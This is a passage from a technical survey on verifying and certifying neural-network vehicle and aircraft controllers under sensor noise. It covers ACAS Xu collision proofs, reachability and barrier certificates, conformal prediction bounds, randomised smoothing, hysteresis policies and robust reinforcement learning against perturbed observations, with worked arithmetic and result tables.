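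Katz and colleagues tested ten properties and proved six. A seventh held for 41 networks, but the solver ran out of time on the other four. It also ran out of time on the eighth property. The ninth failed for an input on which a network disagreed with the lookup table. This disagreement had already appeared in simulations, and the developers planned to fix it by retraining. The tenth property also failed, but less seriously. With a slow, distant intruder, 35 networks could rate "clear of conflict" as the worst option because they had learned from the table a strong bias toward repeating their previous advice, a form of hysteresis. Katz and colleagues considered this acceptable.

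One of the proved properties covers an intruder that is 1,500 to 1,800 feet straight ahead and approaching at 960 feet per second or more, while the aircraft itself flies at 980 or more. None of the 42 networks tested ever advises "clear of conflict" in that situation. But at these speeds the two aircraft meet in less than a second. Even a strong turn, at 3 degrees per second, would shift the aircraft sideways by only about 20 feet in that time, far short of the 500 feet of separation needed to avoid a near mid-air collision. Proving this property therefore rules out a serious fault in the network, but doesn't ensure that the aircraft stay apart.

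A verifier has to include the aircraft's motion to find out whether the advice prevents collisions. In *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, Bak and Tran (2022) worked backwards from collisions. They divided all possible collisions into about 1.3 million small sets. For each set, they calculated where the aircraft must have been one second earlier under each possible turn, ran the networks to see whether they would have advised that turn there, and discarded the cases where they would not. They repeated this until no cases were left or the aircraft were more than 60,760 feet apart, beyond the system's range. They rounded positions, speeds and headings to a grid to keep the number of network runs finite, then replayed every suspected failure with the original networks and no rounding.

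They found real collisions, usually within a minute, even though they assumed perfect sensors, instant compliance with the advice and an intruder that flies straight. In one case, a fast intruder comes up from behind while the aircraft is already moving clear of its path. The system advises a right turn, which causes a collision, with the intruder passing 254 feet away 54 seconds later.

These failures do not contradict the earlier proof, which applies only when the aircraft's speed is at least 980 feet per second. In the four cases that Bak and Tran describe in detail, the aircraft flies at between 111 and 964 feet per second. The proof also concerns a single piece of advice, while the collisions develop over a minute or more, during which the system may advise turn after turn and still bring the two aircraft together.

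In another case, a decision boundary comes from how the system represents angles. Directly behind the aircraft, the intruder's direction jumps from −180 to 180 degrees, although the intruder has hardly moved. The advice then switches from a weak left turn to a strong right turn, and a collision follows a few seconds later. Bak and Tran consider the jump the likely cause. A noisy sensor would make the problem worse, because a tiny error could flip the angle back and forth between the two values. An engineer who verified only a single box around −179.9 degrees would also miss the problem, since the true uncertainty set includes a second box near 180.

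Bak and Tran proved safety for aircraft flying at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second, in 32 minutes on a large server. The proof applies to a version of the system that rounds its inputs to the grid before running the networks, so an operator would have to install that version. The proof also assumes perfect sensing. Allowing for noise would mean running the networks on every grid point within ε of the true state, a larger but still finite set.

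Random testing was much worse than the backward search at finding the failures. For aircraft at the same height, 1.5 million simulated encounters contained about 17 collisions on average. In a hundred such batches, no aircraft that collided was flying faster than 452 feet per second, whereas the backward search found a collision at 882 feet per second.

### Following the vehicle forwards

Marzari and colleagues classify verification methods by three features. The first is whether a method is formal, meaning it rules out unsafe behaviour, or probabilistic, meaning it bounds how likely that behaviour is. The second is whether it covers one decision or a whole run. The third is whether its guarantee is only sound, meaning it never certifies a false property, or also complete, meaning it always reaches an answer given enough time. Only three entries in their comparison cover whole runs, and there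 is no standard benchmark for such methods.

Most closed-loop tools work forwards. They start with a box of possible states, widen it by the sensor error, bound the network's actions, compute where the vehicle could go next, and repeat. Small overestimates accumulate over these steps. For example, a vehicle following a line might move back at each step by half its measured distance from the line. If it starts within 0.2 m of the line and ε is 0.1 m, the reading is within 0.3 m of zero and the correction is at most 0.15 m. If the verifier treats position and correction as unrelated, its bound on the vehicle's distance from the line grows to 0.35 m after one step and 0.575 m after two. In reality the correction nearly always points towards the line, and the vehicle is within 0.15 m after one step and 0.125 m after two. Linear bounds help for the same reason as before, but Marzari and colleagues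 note that the overestimate still grows with the length of the run.

A verifier may also fail to prove that a vehicle will avoid an obstacle because the controller is unsafe. The reachable set must cover every sequence of sensor errors, including the kind that Tuna and colleagues used to trap a memoryless controller at its decision boundary. A sound verifier must then report that a vehicle with a fixed forward speed can crash, and the controller needs to be changed rather than the verifier.

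A controller with memory is harder to verify because its action depends on the memory as well as on the current reading. For recurrent networks, nobody knows in general which memory states can arise. Marzari and colleagues explain that the usual outer bounds include impossible states, which leads to false alarms. ACAS Xu avoids this problem because its memory holds only the previous advice, which has five possible values. Each value has its own networks, so a verifier can check them one by one. The same approach should work for a vehicle that stores only "left" or "right".

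### Proofs without a time limit

Following the reachable set step by step normally proves safety only for a limited time. Zhao, Zeng and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Safe Neural Network Controllers with Barrier Certificates*, remove the limit by training two networks together. One is the controller and the other is a function B, which plays the part of −h in the barrier condition. The system is safe for all time if B meets three requirements:

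1. B is at most zero at every starting state.
2. B is above zero at every unsafe state.
3. Wherever B equals zero, the controller makes it fall.

A path from a starting state to an unsafe one would have to cross the surface where B is zero, and the third requirement prevents that. Training checks the requirements only at sample points, so a solver has to prove that they hold at all the points in between. In one example, a car moving at a constant speed of 1 starts within 1 unit of a straight path and has to stay within 5 units of it. The controller has five hidden neurons, and B has ten.

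Zhao and colleagues give the controller the exact state. If the sensor were noisy, the solver would also have to prove the third requirement for every possible sensor error, which would add a variable for each reading.

The Vehicle project shows how a proof can account for sensor noise and still hold for any length of time. Matthew Daggitt, Wen Kokke and colleagues developed Vehicle, a language for stating what a network has to do. It passes the statement to a network verifier and makes the result available to a proof assistant, a program that checks mathematical proofs. In the main example, a network steers a car along a straight road in a crosswind. The road extends 3 m to either side of the centre line, the wind's push, measured in metres per step, can change by at most 1 from one step to the next, and the sensor is wrong by at most 0.25 m.

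Let p be the car's present sideways position and q its position one step earlier. If nothing changed, the car would move as far in the next step as in the last one and reach 2p − q. The network adds a steering correction c, and the wind adds a change of up to 1 m, so

next position = 2p − q + c + change in wind

The network does not know p and q, only the readings r and s. The verifier proves one property of the network, which is that for all readings between −3.25 and 3.25 m,

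−1.25 < 2r − s + c < 1.25

The rest of the proof is arithmetic. Replacing the two readings with the true positions changes the middle expression by at most 2 × 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.75 m, and the wind adds at most 1 m. The next position is therefore less than 1.25 + 0.75 + 1 = 3 m from the centre, so the car is still on the road. The next reading is within 3.25 m of the centre, so the verified property applies again and the argument repeats for as long as the car drives.

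This is possible because the verifier checks only a single pass through the network, which it can do well, and the proof assistant handles the infinite sequence of steps. Someone still has to find a one-step property that is strong enough. This is easy for the car's task because the right correction changes smoothly with the readings, so there is no decision boundary. With an obstacle in the middle of the road, an upper and a lower limit on c would not be enough, because swerving left and swerving right may both be safe while everything in between is unsafe.

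### When the input is a camera image

A box, which lets each pixel change by up to a small amount, describes camera error poorly. It includes speckled images that no camera would take, but excludes a shadow that darkens a hundred pixels at once by more than that amount. GUARDIAN still uses a box, and bounds the effect of small pixel changes on each image as the aircraft taxis. Verification before deployment instead has to cover every image the aircraft might see.

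Sydney Katz and colleagues (2021) verified a controller that steers an aircraft on a runway using camera images. They put a second network in front of the controller, an image generator trained to produce what the camera would see from a given position. As Ladner and colleagues describe it, the combined network has only four inputs: the aircraft's distance from the centre line, its heading error, and two numbers between −0.8 and 0.8 that represent all other variation in the image. Closed-loop tools can handle four inputs, and Katz and colleagues proved that the controller keeps the aircraft on the runway and guides it towards the centre.

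The proof assumes that the generator can produce an image similar to any the camera takes from the same position. If rain on the lens results in an image that the generator cannot produce, the proof does not cover it. Sydney Katz and colleagues measured how well the generator covered real examples, but this gives only statistical evidence, and the guarantee for the whole system is no stronger than that evidence. The joined network, with about 203,000 parameters, has since become a competition benchmark. The task is to check whether the controller's output stays within a set distance of a simple linear formula. If it does, a closed-loop tool could use the formula in place of the network.

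In their study of a similar taxiing system, Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023) replaced the camera and its network with a table of how often the network mistook one position for another on a representative set of images. A program then calculated the probability that the aircraft leaves the taxiway. This method needs no image generator, but it assumes that the test images are typical and that, given the aircraft's position, each mistake is independent of the last. The second assumption fails if, for example, a stain on the runway causes a steady error over many frames.

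### Mapping the whole unsafe region

A single counterexample shows that a controller can fail, but not how many inputs make it fail. Some newer methods try to find every input within a given region that makes the network choose an unsafe action. An engineer can then collect more training data in the unsafe areas, or build a filter that takes over before the vehicle enters them. Solving this problem exactly is even harder than finding one counterexample, because it amounts to counting all of them.

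Marzari and colleagues compare one exact and three approximate methods. The table shows their results for VCAS, a collision-avoidance network for aircraft, and for a harder task in which an aircraft must get into formation with another. Coverage is the share of the unsafe region that each method found.

| Method | Task | Coverage | Error | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | VCAS | 100% | 0% | 6,352 s |
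| PREMAP | VCAS | 90.8% | 0% | 12.8 s |
| ε-ProVe | VCAS | 90.48% | 0.02% | 0.65 s |
| RF-ProVe | VCAS | 90.5% | 0.06% | 0.3 s |
| PREMAP | Formation | 78.7% | 0% | 656 s |
| ε-ProVe | Formation | 85.02% | 0.3% | 260 s |
| RF-ProVe | Formation | 90.08% | 0.3% | 66 s |

On VCAS, RF-ProVe was about 20,000 times faster than the exact method. The two fastest methods rely on sampling, so their maps come with a statistical guarantee instead of a proof. They also miss about a tenth of the unsafe region. This hardly matters when choosing training data, but it matters a great deal for a safety filter, because a state that is missing from the map may still be unsafe.

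Sensor noise makes the gaps more important. Widening a complete map by ε in every direction gives all the true states from which a noisy reading could trigger the unsafe action. If the map is missing a tenth of the unsafe region, the widened version can miss some of those states. A filter therefore needs a map that contains the whole unsafe region, even if it also includes some harmless states. Methods that compute such outer bounds exist, but according to Marzari and colleagues they do not yet scale well to large policies.

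## Statistical guarantees from samples of sensor error

Margins, common safe actions and most verification methods need a noise bound ε. An engineer can get one by driving the vehicle where its true position is known, recording how far each estimate is from the truth, and choosing ε so that errors rarely exceed it. The guarantee then holds with probability at least 1 − δ instead of always, where δ is a failure probability that the engineer chooses. This works even for Gaussian errors, which have no upper bound, and the engineer does not need to know the shape of the distribution. However, a fraction δ of the errors may be of any size.

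### From measured errors to a noise bound

The usual method is conformal prediction, which Lindemann, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction*, explain for robots and vehicles. The engineer collects K errors, sorts them from smallest to largest, and takes as the bound the one with rank

⌈(K + 1)(1 − δ)⌉

where the brackets mean rounding up. With 199 errors and δ = 0.05, this is the 190th smallest.

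If the next error comes from the same source as the other 199, it is equally likely to take any of the 200 places in the combined ranking. It is within the bound if it takes one of the first 190 places, which has a probability of 190/200, or 95 per cent. The proof holds for any perception network and any distribution of the noise.

Small failure probabilities require a lot of data. The method needs at least (1 − δ)/δ errors, which is 19 for a δ of 5 per cent, 999 for 0.1 per cent and almost a million for one in a million. With fewer, the formula gives a rank higher than K, and the bound is infinite.

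The 95 per cent is also an average over all the calibration sets that the engineer might have collected, but the engineer has only one. For sets of 199 errors, the share of future errors that the bound covers has a standard deviation of about 1.5 percentage points across sets, so an unlucky set may give a bound that covers only 92 per cent. Lindemann and colleagues describe a correction that sets the bound at a higher-ranked error. To be 95 per cent confident that the bound covers at least 95 per cent of future errors, an engineer with 1,000 errors takes the 990th smallest instead of the 951st. With 199 errors, the same correction gives no finite bound.

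All of this assumes that the calibration errors and the next error are *exchangeable*, meaning that every order in which they could arrive is equally likely. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable, but consecutive readings from a single drive may not be. In Rober and colleagues' simulations, each run had its own fixed bias. An engineer who took 199 readings from one run would measure the same bias 199 times and learn almost nothing about the next run. Taking one reading from each of 199 runs would satisfy the assumption.

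### How the risk adds up over a run

Suppose the errors in the vehicle's sideways position are independent and follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.05 m. The 95 per cent bound for one reading is then about 0.10 m. If the vehicle takes 20 readings as it approaches the obstacle, the chance that at least one error exceeds the bound is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64 per cent.

The engineer can avoid this by treating each approach as one sample. The engineer records 199 approaches, notes the largest error in each, and ranks these 199 errors. In this example, the bound is about 0.15 m and covers all 20 readings of a new approach with 95 per cent probability. A controller with hysteresis would need an overlap of just over 0.30 m instead of 0.20 m. The readings within an approach don't have to be independent, but the engineer has to record 199 approaches instead of 199 readings.

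Guarantees derived from single readings can become very weak over a run. *Safe Perception-Based Control under Stochastic Sensor Uncertainty using Conformal Prediction* (Yang, Pappas and colleagues, 2023) used a conformal bound as the ε in a measurement-robust barrier condition. In simulation, a one-tenth-scale racing car drove along a hallway 1.5 m wide and round a corner while a neural network estimated its position from 64 laser distances. The noise lengthened every distance by a random amount, so its distribution was far from Gaussian.

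In their theory, Yang and colleagues calibrate the network separately at each point of a grid of states, take the largest resulting bound, and add an allowance for states between grid points. The bound therefore holds at every state, whichever route the car takes. With δ = 0.25, the bound was 0.34 m. The car stayed safe in 93 of 100 runs of 30 seconds, compared with 16 of 100 when the filter had no margin.

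The theorem guarantees far less than this. The controller holds each action only until the car could have moved 1 cm, then takes a new reading. The guaranteed probability of staying safe over m readings is (1 − δ)ᵐ. With δ = 0.25, that is below 6 per cent after ten readings. A car that can drive at 1 m/s takes at least 3,000 readings in 30 seconds, so the guaranteed probability for the whole run is practically zero. For a 95 per cent guarantee over 3,000 readings, δ would have to be about 0.000017, which requires almost 60,000 noisy readings at every grid point.

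The car did much better than the theorem guaranteed because an error above the bound seldom causes a crash on its own. The car must also be close to a wall, and the error must point the wrong way. The next reading arrives about a hundredth of a second later, which limits how long one bad reading can affect the car. Counting the successful runs gives a more useful guarantee. If the 100 runs were independent, 93 successes give 95 per cent confidence that the success rate in the same simulation is at least about 87 per cent.

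A conformal set can also replace the uncertainty set in the search for a common safe action. Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* on a simulated taxiing task, with a small wheeled robot in place of the aircraft. A network sorted camera images into 15 combinations of position and heading, and its conformal version gave a set that should contain the true combination with a chosen probability. A shield then allowed a turn or a straight move only if, for every combination in the set, some way of continuing kept the risk of failure over the next few steps at or below a limit λ.

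For a robot with perfect perception that always has a permitted action, Scarbro and colleagues proved that the probability of failure over n steps is at most

1 − (1 − λ)ⁿ

With λ = 0.1, this is 96 per cent after 30 steps. To keep it at 1 per cent, λ would have to be about 0.0003.

They had no such theorem for imperfect perception, so they computed the risks from a model of the network's measured mistakes. Raising the confidence of the conformal sets from 95 per cent to 99 or 99.5 per cent made failures rarer, but it also made the sets larger, so the robot more often had no permitted action and got stuck. At 95 per cent confidence, the robot was more likely to complete its run than with an ordinary shield that trusted a single estimate, but at the higher levels it was less likely to do so.

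*Learning Certifiably Robust Controllers Using Fragile Perception* (Sun, Musavi and colleagues, 2022) has the same gap between one state and a whole run. The method runs a perception system on sampled states and fits its errors with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts the likely error and its spread at points between the samples. For each new estimate, the model gives an ellipsoid that should contain the true state. The method then trains a controller and a barrier function together, so that the controller is safe for every state in the ellipsoid. If training fails because the ellipsoids are too large, the method samples more states. More samples cannot help if two very different states look the same to the camera, so the method then lists the estimates that caused the failure. Sun and colleagues tested the method on three systems, including lane keeping from camera images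 in the CARLA simulator.

For any single state, the ellipsoid contains the true value with high probability, but the barrier argument needs the ellipsoid to be right in every state the car passes through. Sun and colleagues also model perception as a fixed function, so the same state always produces the same estimate. A car that stopped in a state where the ellipsoid is wrong would keep getting the same wrong ellipsoid however long it waited.

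### When the controller changes what it sees

A controller affects where the vehicle goes, and therefore what its sensors measure. If an engineer calibrates with one controller and then adds the resulting margin to it, the controller's behavior changes. The vehicle may then go to places where the sensor errors are larger, in which case the calibration errors are not exchangeable with the new ones.

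Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates*, give an example in which the margin itself causes the failure. It involves errors in the model of motion instead of the sensor, but the circle is the same. A number x starts between 0 and 1 and must not fall below 0. According to the controller's model, x changes at the rate u, so a positive action raises x. In reality,

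x′ = −(1 + x)u

so a positive action lowers x. During calibration the controller always applies u = −0.3, which raises x, and every run is safe. In 90 per cent of these runs the model's error never exceeds 1.34.

A safety filter with a margin of 1.34 requires u to be at least 1.34 − 0.5x, a strong positive action that drives x down. Every run now leaves the safe set within the two-second test, and in every run the model's error exceeds 1.34. Without a margin, the same filter would have kept x from falling.

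Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues' remedy is to recalibrate in rounds. After each round they compute a new conformal bound q from the errors under the current controller, and choose the next margin so that

new margin ≥ q + κ × |new margin − old margin|

κ is an upper bound on how much the largest error in a run can change when the margin changes by one unit. For κ = 0.3, an old margin of 2.75 and q = 2.30, the new margin is 2.40.

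They tested this on a simulated maze with 17 round obstacles, where the margin was supposed to cover the error in at least 90 per cent of runs. A margin calibrated only once covered the error in 66.8 per cent of runs. Recalibrating every round without the κ term raised this to 87.2 per cent, and including the term raised it to 99.8 per cent. All runs were safe with all three margins, so the test shows that the method makes the bound valid again but not that it prevents collisions. The method also needs a value for κ. The value given by the general formula grows exponentially with the length of the run, so for long runs an engineer may have to estimate κ from data.

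The circle is harder to break when other road users react to the vehicle. If it keeps a larger distance, other drivers move differently, and the errors in its predictions of their paths change. *Who Moved My Distribution?* (Binny and Dixit, 2025) presents a method that alternates between driving and recalibrating until the bound stops changing. The paper proves that the bound converges if each change in it causes a smaller change in the next bound. In simulations with two and three vehicles, success rates were up to 9.6 per cent higher than with other conformal methods.

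*Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) points out that this kind of convergence does not make the bound valid after each update. Some other methods adjust the bound while the vehicle drives, but they guarantee only an average failure rate over the long run, so a bound could fail 5 per cent of the time with every failure in front of an obstacle. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) instead limits how much the controller can change. It compares how likely the new and calibrated controllers are to behave in a given way, and uses the ratio to set how far the new controller may depart from the calibrated one.

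For a robot among fixed obstacles, the calibration need not depend on the controller. *Perceive With Confidence* (Dixit, Mei and colleagues, 2024) uses rooms as samples instead of images. Its perception network draws boxes around furniture. In each of about 400 calibration rooms, the method finds how much the boxes must grow to enclose all the furniture from every viewpoint. It then ranks the rooms by this amount and uses the ranking to set the enlargement for new rooms. If that enlargement is enough for a new room, it is enough wherever the robot walks in that room, so the guarantee covers a whole run. In practice, "every viewpoint" means a fixed set of sampled positions, and the robot's planner has to choose from the same set.

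Enlarged boxes could block every path, so the robot counts a spot as occupied only if it has been inside a box in every view so far, as in set-membership estimation. In 100 new simulated rooms, the rate of missed obstacles stayed below the chosen limit at every setting, while a conformal method that averaged over viewpoints always exceeded its limit. Dixit and colleagues also tested a four-legged robot in 30 arrangements of four to eight chairs. Across the simulated and physical tests, they report up to 40 per cent better safety than the alternatives, with a modest fall in completed tasks.

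Rooms take a lot of work to sample, and the number sampled limits how low a failure rate the engineer can guarantee. With 400 rooms, even if the engineer enlarges the boxes by the most that any room required, they can be 99 per cent confident only that the failure rate is at most about 1.1 per cent. The guarantee also requires that the calibration rooms resemble the rooms where the robot will work.

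### Averaging the decision over added noise

Conformal prediction measures the sensor's errors and leaves the decision rule alone. Randomised smoothing changes the rule. It adds artificial noise to a reading many times, runs the controller on each noisy copy, and takes the action that comes up most often. Suppose the added noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ and the most common action has a probability p above one half. Then no sensor error smaller than

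σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

can change the choice. Φ⁻¹(p) is the number of standard deviations above the mean at which a fraction p of a bell curve lies below. This distance is the *certified radius*.

A simple rule steers left whenever the reading is left of the centre line. With σ = 0.1 m and a reading 0.15 m to the left, 93.3 per cent of the noisy copies give "left". Φ⁻¹(0.933) is 1.5, so the certified radius is 1.5σ = 0.15 m, which equals the distance to the decision boundary. If the reading is 0.05 m to the left, 69 per cent of the copies give "left" and the radius is 0.05 m. With ε = 0.1 m, only the first choice is secure. Smoothing therefore does not settle which way to steer near the centre line.

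The controller also has to estimate p by sampling. If 933 of 1,000 copies give "left", we can be 99 per cent confident that p is at least about 0.91. Using this lower bound reduces the radius from 0.15 to 0.13 m. A controller that decides ten times a second would have to run its network 10,000 times a second to use this many copies.

Policy smoothing extends the idea to a whole run by adding fresh Gaussian noise to every reading. Suppose that, without sensor errors, the smoothed controller achieves some outcome with probability p. With sensor errors of total size B, it still achieves that outcome with a probability of at least

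Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − B/σ)

where Φ(z) is the fraction of a bell curve that lies below z standard deviations. With p = 0.95, σ = 0.1 m and B = 0.1 m, the guarantee is 74 per cent.

The total size B is the square root of the sum of the squared errors, so it grows with the number of readings. An error of 0.1 m on each of 100 readings gives B = 1 m, and the guarantee is practically zero. To keep B at 0.1 m over 100 readings, the typical error must be about 1 cm. The guarantee is therefore better suited to an attacker who can disturb only a few readings than to a sensor that is always slightly wrong.

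If the outcome is "no collision", the formula limits collisions directly, but a guarantee on reward may not limit them. Suppose a vehicle earns one point per metre on a 100 m course and a crash ends the run with no further penalty. The vehicle could then crash at 95 m in every run and still meet a guaranteed average of 95 points.

Marzari and colleagues group randomised smoothing with PROVEN, another early method for bounding the probability of a bad decision, and note that such methods assume particular kinds of noise or focus on classification. The newer PT-LiRPA adds probabilities to the linear bounds that network verifiers use, and does not assume a specific noise model. For example, the two-neuron network from the previous section sets a speed of four times the distance of the reading from the centre line, and the reading is between −0.05 and 0.15 m. If the speed must stay below 0.55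 m/s, a formal verifier can report only that a violation exists. A probabilistic verifier can report that violations fill about 6 per cent of the range, because they occur only for readings of 0.1375 m or more.

Six per cent of the range can account for more or less than 6 per cent of the readings on the road. The vehicle in this example is actually 0.05 m left of centre. If its sensor has a steady error of 0.09 m to the left, every reading is 0.14 m left of centre and every decision breaks the limit.

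### Taking measurements until an action is safe

A bound that an engineer fixes before the vehicle sets off has to cover everything the vehicle might meet. In *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs*, Feng, Zhu and colleagues (2025) let the bounds tighten during the run. In one example, a train has to stop before a given point on the track. If its brakes slow it by b metres per second squared, it needs v²/(2b) metres to stop from speed v. The shield allows the train to accelerate only if it could still stop before that point after one more control period.

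At the start, the controller does not know how the train's true acceleration differs from the commanded one, so the shield begins with a cautious value of the guaranteed braking b. As the train runs, it computes a better value from measurements of its acceleration, which contain Gaussian noise. At 20 m/s, raising b from 0.5 to 0.8 m/s² shortens the stopping distance from 400 m to 250 m, so the train can keep its speed for 150 m longer than it could under a shield that did not adapt.

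Feng and colleagues avoid proving safety again after every measurement. The designer proves the shield safe once, in advance, with the bounds left as symbols, and the program only has to substitute numbers for the symbols while the train is running. The proof has to show that a tighter bound never turns a safe state into an unsafe one.

Averaging measurements tightens the bounds. If one measurement has a standard deviation of 0.1 m/s², a bound that may fail one time in a thousand must allow for an error of 0.31 m/s². With the average of 25 independent measurements, it must allow for only 0.06 m/s². Each bound has a small chance of being wrong, and these chances add up, so a total risk of 1 per cent allows ten bounds with a risk of 0.1 per cent each. Feng and colleagues show that a learned policy can decide how to use this total risk, for example by waiting until it has enough measurements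 for a useful bound.

The risk here grows with the number of bounds computed, not the number of control steps, because a correct bound on a fixed quantity stays correct for the rest of the run. In another version of the example, the slope of the track varies by at most a known amount per metre, so a bound at one place also gives a looser bound farther on. A bound on a position error that changes with every reading cannot be reused this way. The train examples have no such error because the controller receives its exact position and speed. Averaging does not remove a steady error in the acceleration sensor.

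## Experiments that compare controllers under the same noise

A guarantee covers one controller under stated assumptions. To compare several controllers, an experimenter has to run them all with the same sensor errors. The ranking depends heavily on which errors the experimenter chooses. Some policies that cope well with random noise fail when an adversary picks the errors, and a test with a steady bias cannot reveal dithering.

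### Learned policies with and without memory

De Priester and colleagues tested two standard learning algorithms on tasks with a decision boundary. In their obstacle task, the vehicle that crashed from the centre line used DQN (deep Q-network), which scores a fixed list of actions and takes the highest-scoring one. Their other task used PPO (proximal policy optimisation), which here outputs a continuous action. In that task, a point moves around a circle of radius 1, at a speed of up to 1 in either direction, and has to reach a target on the circle. From the position opposite the target, both routes are the same length. PPO learned to go clockwise from the upper half and counterclockwise from the lower half. With noise of magnitude 0.1 in the measured position, a point that started opposite the target was still near its start after four seconds. Points that started farther to either side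 reached the target.

The remedy, HyRL, adds hysteresis to a trained policy in seven steps:

1. Train a policy on the whole task with any reinforcement learning algorithm.
2. Find the policy's decision boundary.
3. Divide the states into two regions that meet at the boundary.
4. Make a copy of the policy for each region.
5. Run each copy backwards in time from near the boundary, and add the states this reaches on the far side to that copy's region. The two regions now overlap.
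6. Retrain each copy on its enlarged region.
7. Store which copy is in control, and switch to the other only when the estimate leaves the current copy's region.

De Priester and colleagues argue that the retraining takes no more computation than the original training. Each copy starts from a trained policy and no longer has to learn a sudden jump between opposite actions, which is hard for a network whose output varies continuously.

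On the circle, running backwards for half a second produced an overlap of 0.26π (about 0.82) radians. With noise of 0.1 radians, HyRL reached the target from the point where PPO got stuck, whichever direction it started in. It also steered the vehicle past the obstacle under the noise that made DQN crash. The paper shows individual runs from five starting positions in each task. These runs demonstrate the mechanism but do not establish a crash rate.

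The paper requires the overlap to be wider than the noise magnitude ε. If errors can go in either direction, the overlap must be wider than 2ε to rule out reversals caused by noise alone. The circle's overlap easily meets this stricter condition, but the evidence for the obstacle is less clear. Vehicles that started 0.055 to either side of centre went left or right according to their stored choice, so the paper concludes that the overlap is at least 0.11. This is wider than the noise of 0.1, but the stricter condition requires more than 0.2.

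The real overlap may well be wider than 0.11. If a switching line lay exactly at −0.055, a vehicle that started there with "left" stored would switch at the first reading that erred to the right. A designer can also control the width through the time spent running backwards. This vehicle moves sideways at a speed of at most 1, so T seconds give an overlap of at most 2T. With noise of 0.1, T must be above 0.1 seconds.

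### Training against worst-case readings

Another approach is to train a single network whose actions barely change when its reading is slightly wrong. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) treats this as a game. At every step, an adversary can replace the true state with any reading within a fixed distance ε of it, and the controller acts on that reading.

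In one example from Zhang and colleagues, a controller can earn a point at every step by choosing correctly in each of three states. Each point counts 1 per cent less than the one before, so the total is 100. If an adversary can pass off any state as any other, it can make this controller choose wrongly every time, and the total falls to zero. A controller that ignores its readings and flips a coin earns 50 on average, with or without the adversary. Zhang and colleagues also prove that such a game may have no best memoryless controller, because doing better from one state can mean doing worse from another.

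The training method adds a penalty to the usual objective. For each state the controller visits, a program looks for the reading within ε of it that changes the action most, and the penalty grows with that change. The program either uses a gradient search or bounds the change with the linear bounds that network verifiers use. For a controller that scores a list of actions, the penalty favors a wider action margin, up to a fixed lead for the best action at every reading within ε.

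The motivation for the penalty is a theorem that the reward lost to the worst adversary is at most a constant times the largest change in action probabilities that a reading within ε can cause. Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026), in *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning*, found a small mistake in the constant, which with the same 1 per cent discount should be 20,000 times the largest reward per step, not 19,802 times. Either way, the bound is too loose to certify a controller. The total reward can never change by more than 200 times the largest reward per step, so the bound is informative only if the action probabilities change by less than 1 per cent.

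The experiments used simulated robots that earn reward by moving forward. The table gives average rewards over 50 episodes for ordinary PPO and for the gradient-search version of PPO with the penalty.

| Robot and ε | Training | No noise | Random noise | Strongest attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper (one leg), 0.075 | Ordinary | 3,168 | 2,915 | 734 |
| | With penalty | 3,523 | 3,080 | 1,403 |
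| Walker2d (two legs), 0.05 | Ordinary | 4,620 | 4,480 | 914 |
| | With penalty | 4,912 | 4,895 | 2,468 |
| Humanoid, 0.075 | Ordinary | 5,271 | 5,648 | 884 |
| | With penalty | 6,624 | 6,614 | 6,074 |

Random noise reduced the ordinary policies' reward by at most 8 per cent, while the strongest attack of the same size reduced it by 77 to 83 per cent. A policy that passes a test with random noise may therefore have no protection against the worst case, and a poor result under attack is weak evidence of how a policy will perform with an ordinary sensor. Training on attacked readings, an alternative to the penalty, made performance worse. When an adversary altered the readings in half the training steps, the Hopper policy received a reward of only 174, even without noise.

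Zhang and colleagues also tested Atari games, with each pixel allowed to change by one brightness level out of 255. In Pong, where scores run from −21 to 21, an attack lowered the ordinary DQN's score from 21 to −21. With the penalty and linear bounds, DQN kept its score of 21, and the bounds proved that no permitted change could alter any of its actions. In the driving game RoadRunner, the method could prove this for only 47.5 per cent of the actions, although the attacks tried did not lower the score. In Freeway, the protection reduced the score without noise from 34 to 30.

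For a vehicle in front of an obstacle, the penalty conflicts with the task. It discourages the controller from changing its action between nearby states, but a memoryless controller has to change from left to right somewhere. Training can move that boundary to places the vehicle seldom visits, or it can make the steering change gradually, so that a vehicle on the centre line drives straight ahead. The walking tasks do not involve this choice, so their results do not show which effect would be stronger. *RobustRLlib* (2026), a shared library and benchmark for these methods, includes a maze and a car-racing task, where such choices are more likely to arise.

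Memory may help here too. Zhang and Chen (2021), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*, trained a second network as the adversary, alternating between improving it and improving the controller. The learned adversary was much stronger than earlier attacks, and a recurrent controller could withstand it better than one without memory.

Andam and colleagues ran a much larger comparison in September 2026. They trained eight kinds of policy and attacked each with 2,328 learned adversaries per task. Three of the methods were already established:

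- SA is the penalty of Zhang and colleagues.
- Radial trains the policy as if noise made its good actions as unlikely as possible and its bad ones as likely as possible.
- WocaR-RL estimates how well each action would turn out under the worst attack and favours those that hold up.

Two more policies combine SA with Radial and with WocaR-RL. The other three, called RaC, treat robustness as a constraint and adjust the penalty's weight during training, raising it when the policy is too fragile. Each cell in the table gives the reward without noise, then the lowest reward under the three families of attack.

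| Method | HalfCheetah, ε = 0.15 | Hopper, ε = 0.075 | Walker2d, ε = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SA | 4,903 / 3,796 | 3,555 / 1,129 | 6,129 / 401 |
| RaC-SA | 4,983 / 4,802 | 2,276 / 1,074 | 5,763 / 3,866 |
| Radial | 4,054 / 4,028 | 3,487 / 859 | 3,114 / 543 |
| Radial + SA | 5,272 / 4,614 | 2,877 / 1,054 | 4,588 / 3,977 |
| RaC-Radial | 5,903 / 3,728 | 2,617 / 1,487 | 5,585 / 4,644 |
| WocaR-RL | 5,666 / −89 | 3,317 / 596 | 6,403 / 185 |
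| WocaR-RL + SA | 4,786 / 4,397 | 3,147 / 1,151 | 4,800 / 4,444 |
| RaC-Mono | 5,335 / 4,670 | 2,782 / 1,157 | 4,434 / 1,603 |

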